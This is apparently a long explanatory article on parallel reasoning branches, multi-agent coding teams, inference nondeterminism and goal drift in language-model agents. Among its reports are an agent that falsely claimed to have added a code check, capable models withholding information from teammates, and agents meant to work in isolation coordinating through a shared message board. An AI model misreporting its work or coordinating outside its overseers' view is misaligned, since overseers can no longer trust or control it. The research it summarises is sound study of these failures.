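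The result can arrive at any moment, so each branch writes self-contained thoughts of at most 25 words. An interruption then spoils only the thought in progress. The software adds up to five finished thoughts per branch to the result, and the agent reads them before its next decision. No vote is needed because the branches offer advice on one plan instead of proposing rival answers.

Sun and colleagues tested three models on three sets of tasks. The share of tasks solved changed significantly in only two of the nine combinations, rising by 12.4 and 10.2 percentage points on terminal tasks. In a timed comparison on 50 software-repair tasks, the median time fell from 257 to 229 seconds, or 10.9%. The price per task rose by 66% for the model in the timed comparison and by 152% and 182% for the other two, mainly because every branch must read the conversation so far. Keeping only the branch that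 looks for alternatives reduced the extra cost to between 16% and 36%.

The researchers also tested the main line without the branches, giving it at least as much extra reasoning as the branches had produced. On the repair tasks, a DeepSeek model working this way solved 49.3% and wrote 54,500 tokens in sequence. With the side branches, it solved 52.0% and wrote 20,300 tokens in sequence. The difference in success is only four tasks out of 150, so the clearer advantage is the shorter wait.

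Many pauses were too short to be useful, and only 29% of turns produced any finished thoughts. When the agent waited for its branches to finish, its success rate rose to 56.7%, but waiting more than doubled the text it had to produce in sequence.

### Branches that read each other's work

Branches could avoid duplicating work if each could read what the others were writing. Normally each branch has its own cache of the model's stored results for earlier tokens. In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) give several copies of a model one shared cache, so each copy can attend to the others' tokens almost as soon as they appear. The copies must divide the task themselves. According to the paper, modern reasoning models can work this way without further training.

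*Group Think* (2025) proposes a similar design, in which every new token can draw on all the earlier tokens of every thread. If one thread writes that it has started on the case where *x* is negative, another can switch to the positive case mid-sentence. If the threads were separate, that switch would have to wait until they joined.

Branches that share their partial work can still duplicate it. When two branches choose their next tokens at the same moment, neither has access to the other's choice, so both may start on the same case, much as a diffusion model that chooses several tokens at once can mix two film titles. But they can detect the overlap a few tokens later and change course. Sharing also makes the branches less suitable for voting. If one branch writes down a wrong intermediate result and the others adopt it, their agreement is no longer independent evidence.

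### Several search paths in one vector

Some researchers hope to avoid separate branches. Sampling a token commits a model to one option. Coconut, a method from 2024, instead feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token. Because a vector can be a sum of several others, it might represent several options at once.

Suppose a model is looking for a route from A, which connects to B, C and D. Its first thought could contain all three, and its second could contain every point they lead to. This is breadth-first search, and it would take one pass per step regardless of the number of routes. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) presents Coconut as a demonstration that models can do this.

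More recent evidence is mixed. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) examined a different method on maths problems with several possible solutions, and found that the model's internal steps supported three or four solution paths on average. But different solutions to one problem often share intermediate numbers, so this doesn't prove that the model was weighing alternatives. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) pointed out that a real search must hold competing candidates, including wrong ones, at the same time. It re-examined Coconut's apparent breadth-first search and concluded that such readable patterns aren't enough to explain how a model reasons.

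*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) compared three ways of getting a model to reason in vectors. Only models trained from scratch to do this showed signs of holding several candidates at once. In models adapted from ordinary language models, with or without further training, the mixture of candidates collapsed or the model used a shortcut that didn't need it. The paper's explanation for the models without further training is that ordinary training teaches a model to commit to a single token. This fits the experiment in which Claude's middle layers settled on one country when the input was a blend of two.

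Soft Thinking, which feeds the model a weighted average of candidate tokens, seems to have the same weakness. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites an analysis in which the most likely token dominated the model's next predictions, so the result resembled ordinary single-path reasoning. It also cites experiments in which Coconut and a similar method, CODI, gained nothing from training on several valid solutions per problem.

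For now, the claim is plausible for small models built for the purpose but weak for adapted language models. Even a successful search would be limited by how many candidates a vector can hold without too much interference. If every point leads to three new ones, there are 59,049 candidates after ten steps. By the earlier estimate for random directions, in a vector of 4,096 numbers they would cause interference of about 3.8, compared with a signal of 1. *The Illusion of Superposition?* also found that the width of the vectors, not the number of layers, determined whether models trained from scratch succeeded.

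### Work that has to happen in order

However a system arranges its branches, some steps have to wait for others. An agent can't choose a repair before the test reveals the error. Amdahl's law gives the resulting limit on speed. If a fraction *s* of the work must happen in order and the rest divides evenly among *N* branches, the speedup is

$$\frac{1}{s+\dfrac{1-s}{N}}$$

If *s* is 30%, eight branches give a speedup of at most 1/(0.3 + 0.7/8), or about 2.6. Even unlimited branches can't exceed 3.3.

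Branches rarely divide the work evenly. In the solutions that ThreadWeaver's model wrote for its own training, 68% of the text was in parallel blocks, with about 2.5 threads per block. Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of about 1.7, but the actual speedup was 1.22. Each block contained around 2,500 tokens but shortened the longest path by only about 500, so one thread usually did most of the work while the join waited for it.

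Some tasks that look sequential can be split. If five objects go through 100 swaps, one branch can work out the net effect of the first 50 while another does the same for the last 50, without knowing where the first 50 left each object. The join only has to combine the two effects. Whether a task can be split therefore depends partly on finding a method that allows it.

A single forward pass has a stricter limit because its number of layers is fixed. A model with 32 layers, such as Gaperon, makes 64 additions in sequence whether the prompt describes ten swaps or 10,000. Complexity theorists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute in one pass only what a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit can. Most of them believe, but have not proved, that no such circuit of reasonable size can track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps.

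Writing out steps removes this limit, because each written token starts another pass that can build on earlier results. Over 1,000 tokens, a 32-layer model can perform up to 64,000 additions in sequence. This is probably one reason why written reasoning let models follow much longer series of swaps in Dai and Fan's tests. Feeding a vector back as input also adds depth, but running branches in parallel doesn't. Eight branches of 1,000 tokens do eight times the work of one, but until they are joined, no branch can build on more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

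## Several agents working on one job

Parallel branches of reasoning produce only text, which a model can compare before acting on it. Agents also edit files and run programs, so one agent can change something that another is relying on while both are still working. A developer who puts several agents on one job has to decide who holds the plan, how much of the others' work each agent can read, and who combines the results.

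Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare a single agent with four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds the plan | What agents can read | Who combines the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent has its own | Nothing from the others | Software joins the outputs |
| Centralised | A coordinating agent | The coordinator reads every worker's results | The coordinator |
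| Decentralised | Nobody in particular | Every agent reads every other agent's messages | The group, by discussion |
| Mixed | A coordinating agent | As in the centralised case, plus some messages between workers | The coordinator |

### When a team beats one agent

Kim and colleagues tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations in the latest version of the study. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so each agent in a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone. The table gives a single agent's success rate on four of the task sets and the relative change in that rate under each arrangement.

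| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% | +73% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% | −39% |

The 81% gain is a rise from 35% to 63% of tasks solved. Financial questions divide well. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at the effect on operations. The coordinator then combines their findings.

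Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in sequence. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs hardly needed an agent. Messages between the agents used up budget they needed for the task. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

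The version published in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, puts more weight on how well one agent does alone. Once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, extra agents are unlikely to help. This rule matched the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set that the researchers checked. They present it as a practical guide, not a general law.

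With only six sets of tasks, this explanation is hard to separate from the one about dividing the work. Financial analysis divides well and was hard for a single agent, while the Minecraft tasks were sequential and easier. A low single-agent score also doesn't guarantee that a team will do better. On command-line tasks, a single agent solved 34% and a centralised team solved 28%.

Other evidence also suggests that specialisation has to solve a real problem to be worth the overhead. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* reports that dividing a simulated Mars rover's decisions among specialist agents brought no measurable gain over one model with all the information. But The Decoder, a technology news site, describes experiments in which structured teams beat a single agent when the input text was badly corrupted, because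 dividing the work helped filter out the noise. Weaker models gained more from teams than stronger ones did.

Kim and colleagues' fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out a common reason for using a team, which is to finish sooner by using more computing power. By Amdahl's law, the extra power speeds up the job only if enough of the work can run in parallel.

### What an error amplification of 17.2 means

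Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures cannot be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent already failed on 53% of tasks and a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often.

The plain ratio is

$$A_{\text{task}}=\frac{1-P_{\text{team}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}}$$

where *P* is the share of tasks solved. Independent agents solved 37.0% on average and a single agent solved 46.6%, which gives 0.630/0.534, or about 1.18. For centralised teams, which solved 46.3%, the ratio is 1.01.

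The larger figures are estimates, based on the text of the agents' logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, with a single agent set at 1. They are hard to interpret because independent agents exchanged no messages that could go wrong and took only 58% more turns than a single agent, so 17.2 can't describe their total work. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for the other measures, error amplification did not predict success by itself, but it did in combination with a single agent's success rate.

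A coordinator may still catch mistakes. The rate at which agents left out information they had already established was 8% in centralised teams and 24% among independent agents. The independent agents had no check on their work, not even a majority vote, so we can infer little about voting from their results. More communication isn't always better. The rate of misunderstood messages, clashes over tasks and similar failures was 12% in mixed teams and 2% in centralised ones.

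### Two agents in one codebase

Software is convenient for studying teamwork because researchers can combine the agents' work and test whether it runs. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible, but their reference solutions conflict in 77% of tasks. For example, one agent might change how a program saves images while the other adds backups to the same saving process.

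Two agents work on separate copies of the code. Each is told only about the feature it must add, but they can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent assigned both features.

On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of this drop may be unrelated to teamwork, since each extra agent probably adds another feature that can fail.

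The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages to each other. This significantly reduced the number of merge conflicts, where two changes affect the same lines, but it did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents avoided a conflict by agreeing on which lines each would edit, but they never discussed the values their code should use, and the program failed.

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, an agent clearly announced its work, but its partner carried on as if that work would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain the check. Its partner could not have found out because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26% were communication breakdowns,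 such as unanswered questions.

The problem also occurs outside coding. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that models that solved mazes well alone often did worse when they worked together.

The models in CooperBench date from 2025, but newer ones have similar trouble. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models. Here two programmers each give a request to their own agent, and neither agent knows about the other unless the researchers tell it. There are two kinds of task:

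- **Complementary requests** need a shared interface. One agent might write a function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary.
- **Contradictory requests** compete for the same code, although a solution that satisfies both exists. Two new options might both use the same position in a command, for example.

One Opus agent with both requests solved 62% of contradictory tasks and 86% of complementary ones. Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, solved 16% and 57%. In a separate experiment, agents could check their work against the tests for their own requests. A single agent then solved 98% of contradictory tasks, but a parallel pair solved only 38%, so getting each half right was not enough to make the combined work succeed.

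These scores can't be compared directly with CooperBench scores because the tasks differ. Mediratta and colleagues also kept only tasks that require coordination, so the scores don't measure how often agents interfere with each other in ordinary work.

### Changes that merge cleanly and fail together

Merge software compares lines of text, so it can miss conflicts in what the code does. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that reads prices from a database. One agent makes the service faster by adding a cache, which keeps a temporary copy of each price the service has looked up. The agent also changes the existing update function to delete the cached copy whenever it updates a price. Meanwhile, another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once. This function writes directly to the database, which was correct in the version of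 the code that the second agent started from. In the merged code, however, it leaves the old copies in the cache, so the service can return outdated prices.

Each change works on its own, and the two merge without a textual conflict. Suppose a product costs 100 and the new function changes its price to 80.

| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user looks up the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
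| The new function changes it | 80 | 100 | – |
| The user looks it up again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The last answer should be 80. The first agent added a rule that every update must clear the cached copy, and the second agent had no information about that rule.

To measure such conflicts, Xia and colleagues count the tests that fail only when both changes are present:

$$\Delta=\left|F_{\text{merged}}\setminus(F_1\cup F_2)\right|$$

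Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the sets of tests that fail with each change alone, and $F_{\text{merged}}$ is the set that fails with both applied. All three sets must come from running the same tests. At first, the researchers tested each change only on its own task but the merged code on both tasks, so a change that broke the other task by itself looked like a conflict between the two changes.

With this corrected, conflicts almost disappeared from tasks drawn from the history of Django, a widely used web framework. Agents worked on 417 pairs of these tasks, and only one of 834 runs had a conflict. But when the researchers constructed pairs of tasks in which one change altered a Django function that the other relied on, 105 of 108 runs failed.

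The real frequency probably lies between these extremes. The historical changes had already passed human review, which may have removed incompatibilities. The historical sample also excluded pairs whose original changes conflicted textually, about 36% of the candidates in one batch. The constructed tasks, however, forced the agent to use a function that was about to change.

A short message describing the other change prevented 82% of the failures on the constructed tasks. Messages were far less effective in CooperBench, but this message was complete and accurate, and the agent received it before starting. Agents working at the same time can usually describe only plans or unfinished code.

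### Messages and hand-offs

Mediratta and colleagues compared several remedies on the same tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by Opus 4.8 and the average for the open-weight models, each run in two coding programs.

| Arrangement | Opus, contradictory | Opus, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent has both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
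| One agent delegates both | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| In parallel, unaware | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| In parallel, told of each other | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| In parallel, free messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| In parallel, messages at checkpoints | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| In parallel, messages and both requests | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

Telling agents about each other made little difference. Letting them message each other helped somewhat, especially on complementary tasks, but cost more. The best message system for Opus gave each agent a private inbox and set checkpoints. It reached 32% on contradictory tasks and 77% on complementary ones.

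The agents mostly discussed the right subjects. In 59% of conversations about contradictory tasks, they reached a concrete agreement about names, interfaces or who would edit what. But they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work, so they left about a third of them unread and read fewer than a quarter before their first edit. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed, for example because each agent left the merging to the other.

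Giving each agent its partner's request helped far more than a message channel alone. Most pairs then assigned the disputed code to one agent, and these pairs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of these conversations, one agent withdrew and the other took on both requests alone.

Better models may not fix this by themselves. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* tested eight models instructed to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, while explicit communication rules roughly doubled the performance of models whose main problem was competence.

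The most effective practical remedy in Mediratta and colleagues' comparison was to have the agents work in turn, with the second starting from the first's finished work. This matches the informed condition that Xia and colleagues used as their ideal. For Opus, working in turn used only 12–18% more computation than giving both requests to a single agent. Giving each agent a second turn used much more computation and brought no clear improvement.

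Agents can also do worse with more information about earlier work. When Opus agents could read the history of who had changed what, the share of hand-offs in which the second agent overwrote the first agent's work rose from 15% to 30%. Agents often treated the earlier edits as mistaken attempts at the request they had been given. Without the history, they sometimes accepted the same code as existing behaviour and built on it.

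Hand-offs also lose the time that parallel work was supposed to save, because each agent must wait for the ones before it. With 100 agents, the last would wait for the other 99.

### Locks, shared records and planning ahead

Agents can keep working in parallel if they avoid taking the same task. A lock reserves a task for the agent working on it, and a shared record, much like the blackboard in Hearsay-II, lists which tasks are finished. Sarkar (2026) compared these methods in *Before the Pull Request*, using 32 simulated agents that chose from a common pool of tasks.

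| Coordination | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 2.3 |
| Locks only | 64% | 3.8 |
| Locks and a shared record | 0% | 8.0 |

Locks alone left most of the duplication because a lock ends when the task is finished, so another agent can then reserve the task and do it again. The record of finished tasks prevents this, but only if agents read and respect it. Sarkar's simulated agents were simple programs whose fixed rules made them skip any task marked as finished, so the absence of duplicates follows almost directly from the design. Sarkar was also testing Sarkar's own tool. The experiment explains well why the two methods belong together, but not how much language-model agents would gain.

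Neither method would have caught the error with the cached prices. Adding a cache and adding bulk updates are different tasks, so the agents could have reserved and completed both, and the record would have shown no problem. To prevent that error, someone has to notice that one task depends on the other.

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, treats this as a scheduling problem. Before work starts, each task has to declare which files it will change and which interfaces it relies on. The planner then does two things:

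1. It divides the work so that agents running at the same time never edit the same file.
2. It orders the merges so that a change to an interface comes before any code that uses the interface.

If the declarations are complete and the agents keep to their files, textual conflicts can't occur. Muku first tested the planner in nine scripted scenarios. The combined work succeeded in one scenario without coordination, in four when agents received a warning about each other's edits, and in all nine with the planner. Warnings worked as well as planning when agents had time to act on them, but came too late when agents edited simultaneously.

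In a test with real agents, one agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents while another wrote code to add up the invoices. With the planner, the combined program worked in all 15 runs with Opus 4.8. It never worked when the agents had no coordination or got warnings instead of the planner. GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five of its runs with the planner, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five.

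Part of this gain probably comes from better information rather than scheduling. The planner gave the second agent the exact details of the new field, while the warning was only that a teammate might be editing a file. Muku also built the planner being tested and declared the files and dependencies by hand. In a real project, finding the dependencies may be the hardest part. A planner could have caught the pricing error only if someone had declared that every function that updates prices relies on the caching rule.

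### Large systems that work

Some developers have reported success with far more than two agents. Mediratta and colleagues cite the coding company Cursor's January 2026 account of long-running coding agents as an example of large groups working towards a shared goal. They also cite OpenAI's September 2026 account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem as evidence that such groups can search for mathematical proofs.

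Both cases differ from ParallACT, Mediratta and colleagues' test, in ways that should make coordination easier. In the first kind of system, as they describe it, one person sets the goal and a central planner divides it into compatible parts. In the second, the agents know that they are working together. Proof search has a further advantage because failed attempts don't damage other attempts, and a correct proof of one step stays correct whatever the other agents do, whereas an agent working on a shared program can break working code.

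Agents may also coordinate when developers don't want them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to work in isolation had coordinated through a shared message board.

These accounts show that large groups of agents can finish substantial work. They are weaker evidence that a group does better than one agent. Testing that would require giving a single agent the same goal, tools and computing budget.

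## Keeping behaviour consistent across runs and over long tasks

Even a single model can give different answers to the same question, mainly because of sampling. But answers from commercial services also vary when the software always picks the most likely token, which should produce the same answer every time.

### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order:

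$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0\qquad\quad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ doesn't change the stored value, so the 0.1 is lost to rounding. A forward pass contains billions of additions, and parallel hardware often splits a long sum among several processors and then combines their partial results. Changing the split changes the rounding. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied for first place, they can change which one the software picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

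*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) attributes differences between runs mainly to the way a server processes several users' requests together. How the server splits its sums depends on the number of requests. When there are many, each processor can work through whole sums by itself, but when there are few, several processors share one sum because some would otherwise be idle. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is, although no information passes between users. The paper rejects the usual explanation, that processors finish in an unpredictable order, for ordinary forward passes, because repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

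To measure the effect, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

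The remedy is to add the numbers in each sum in the same order, however many requests there are. For attention, this means fixing the size of the pieces a long text is cut into, instead of the number of pieces, so that 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. This change made all 1,000 answers identical, but it slowed the software. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first consistent version. Improving the attention code reduced this to 42 seconds.

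Rounding also matters in reinforcement learning, where one program often generates a model's answers and another updates the model. If the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model's rewards collapsed partway through training without a correction for this mismatch. Training went smoothly with a statistical correction, and also when the two programs matched exactly.

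Removing these differences makes answers repeatable only for identical inputs. A patient who rewords a question about a dose may still get a different answer, and a model that gets the dose wrong will repeat the mistake every time.

### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 6, 6, 6 and 6, and another answers 6, 14, 6 and 14. Every answer is off by 4, so both models have a mean squared error of 16. But the first model always errs in the same direction, while the second is right on average and its answers scatter. A standard formula separates the two kinds of error:

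$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i(y_i-t)^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(\bar y-t)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $t$ is the right answer, $y_i$ is the answer in attempt *i*, and $\bar y$ is the average answer. The first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. A third model that answers 6, 6, 6 and 14 has an average of 8, so its error of 16 consists of a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 12.

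Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0, 1 and 0.75 for the three models above. In multiple-choice tests, where an answer is a set of probabilities *f* for the options, they used a similar formula:

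$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(c)\big]=-\log\bar f(c)+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]$$

The correct option is *c*, and $\bar f$ is a kind of average of the model's answers, calculated from log probabilities. The last term measures how far individual answers typically are from that average.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions usually require more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median varied much more than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

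The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error that came from variance stayed about the same or rose slightly. In another experiment, small transformers learned to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a function step by step. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

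Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. With *E* independent answers, a squared bias of *B* and a variance of *V*, error-incoherence becomes

$$\frac{V/E}{B+V/E}$$

For the model that answered 6, 6, 6 and 14, averaging four answers at a time would lower the variance from 12 to 3, and the share of error due to variance from 75% to 43%. Averaging reduced o4-mini's variance at the predicted rate. Agents often can't use this method because they can't undo their actions and try again.

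Allowing the models to reason for longer also made their errors slightly more consistent, except for Sonnet 4. So length alone probably doesn't explain why longer attempts are less consistent. For example, a model may reason for longer when it is uncertain, and that uncertainty could also make its answers vary.

### What scattered errors imply

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that their measure doesn't account for the size of a model's errors. It counts a nearly perfect model as incoherent if its few errors are scattered, and a broken model as coherent if it gives the same answer to everything. RobertM also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. The small models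 in the imitation experiment missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, so their failure isn't evidence about whether a capable model would pursue a wrong goal.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it. But he defended the paper, arguing that larger models did not reliably make more consistent errors and that the link between longer tasks and scattered errors was extremely robust. He also considers a model with scattered errors safer than one with consistent errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and change over time.

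The experiments compare separate attempts, so they can't show whether the actions within one attempt serve a single goal, or whether a wrong goal would change over time. An agent that competently pursued a different wrong goal in each attempt would have high variance. In the discussion of RobertM's post, a member of the team acknowledged that they had not studied consistency within an attempt, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured.

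*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions the explanation for why answers vary more when the reasoning is longer. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, in which case the variation comes from the questions, not the models. Another response, *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Neither objection changes the finding that longer attempts are less repeatable, but both make it harder to predict how more capable models will fail.

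### What holds an agent to its goal

An agent on a long task can also start with the right goal and gradually stop pursuing it, which researchers call goal drift. The latent plans researchers have found inside language models mostly concern the next few words or the end of a line, so a goal that has to last for hours must persist mainly as text. The agent's context, which is the text the model can read on each pass, usually starts with the agent's instructions, followed by its own notes, plans and earlier decisions.

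When an agent's context gets too long, software often replaces part of it with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns that this compression can silently erase content. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent can no longer follow it.

Agents can drift from their goals even when they still have their instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this in a stock-trading simulation. Each agent managed a fund with one goal, such as low emissions, while news reports and emails pushed it towards another, such as high profits. None of the messages directly told it to change its goal. The researchers measured the share of its budget that the agent invested in stocks that suited its assigned goal, with and without this pressure. If the pressure reduced that share from 80% to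 60%, the drift score would be 0.2.

All four agents drifted when their instructions only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions called the assigned goal the agent's only goal and told the agent to ignore the other.

Clear instructions were less effective when the agents had to change course. In another test, they first had to pursue profit as a step towards their main goal of lowering emissions, and then return to that goal. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agents had more trouble selling unsuitable stocks they already held than avoiding new ones.

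One possible cause is that instructions lose influence as the text after them grows. Mittal explained forgotten formatting rules the same way. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and the agents generally drifted much less. When the researchers instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies.

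Arike and colleagues conclude that agents tend to continue patterns of behaviour in their context. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The test with random strings also can't distinguish a new goal from no goal, since an agent that copies nonsense stops trading and gets the highest possible drift score.

If agents copy earlier behaviour, a record of good behaviour should help them. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a run that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had started, and Sonnet drifted more than usual when it continued one of GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that a plan that restates the goal could help an agent stick to it, much as MIRROR's written summaries helped models keep track of a user's safety needs.

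### Drift in newer models

Newer models resist pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading simulation with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o mini did under the same conditions.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. In a similar test that began with a long period under a temporary goal, most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

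This is a risk for agents that work in turn, because a capable agent may continue a weaker one's mistakes. But some of the drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini had trouble keeping fully to its goal until the instructions explained that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to be used for that goal. The effect of an inherited record also varied greatly between the trading simulation and a hospital emergency room simulation, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

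A model's choice between two conflicting instructions did not reliably predict how well it would resist drift. Menon and colleagues gave the models one goal in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it had drifted in several other tests. The Gemini models usually followed the user, even though they had resisted drift better than Qwen.

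Resisting distraction can also make an agent harder to redirect. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps and let each model continue its own run. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old one, although neither had drifted under ordinary pressure. Sonnet usually switched when reasoning was turned on.

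Much longer runs can fail suddenly instead of drifting. *The Horizon Gap* describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but in some runs every model fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly related to how full the context was, so a larger context alone would probably not prevent them.

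Developers could also have a second agent watch the first. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* trains a separate agent to supervise the work and steer the system back to its goal when it drifts, while the models doing the work stay unchanged. This avoids training those models on long tasks, which would be expensive and could fit them too closely to the training environment. But the supervisor also has to keep to the original goal throughout the task.

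### The Assistant's point of view

Users expect an assistant to have much the same character in every task, even though its instructions differ. Developers shape this character in post-training, the further training that turns a text-continuing model into an assistant. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a view called the persona selection model, in which Claude is something like a character in a story that an AI generates.

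*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports evidence that post-training changes a model's shared concepts as well as its replies. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training. They found that its J-space, which represents words the model is poised to say, had come to reflect the point of view of the Assistant, the character that answers the user. Reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the user's message.

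The J-space also contained signs that the model was monitoring its own behaviour. The concept "fictional" accompanied its responses when it played a character other than Claude. "BUT" appeared when researchers had written the start of a reply that went against the model's preferences, and "damn" appeared when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. These readings suggest that the Assistant's point of view can persist while the model plays another role, but they don't show that this point of view controls what the model does.

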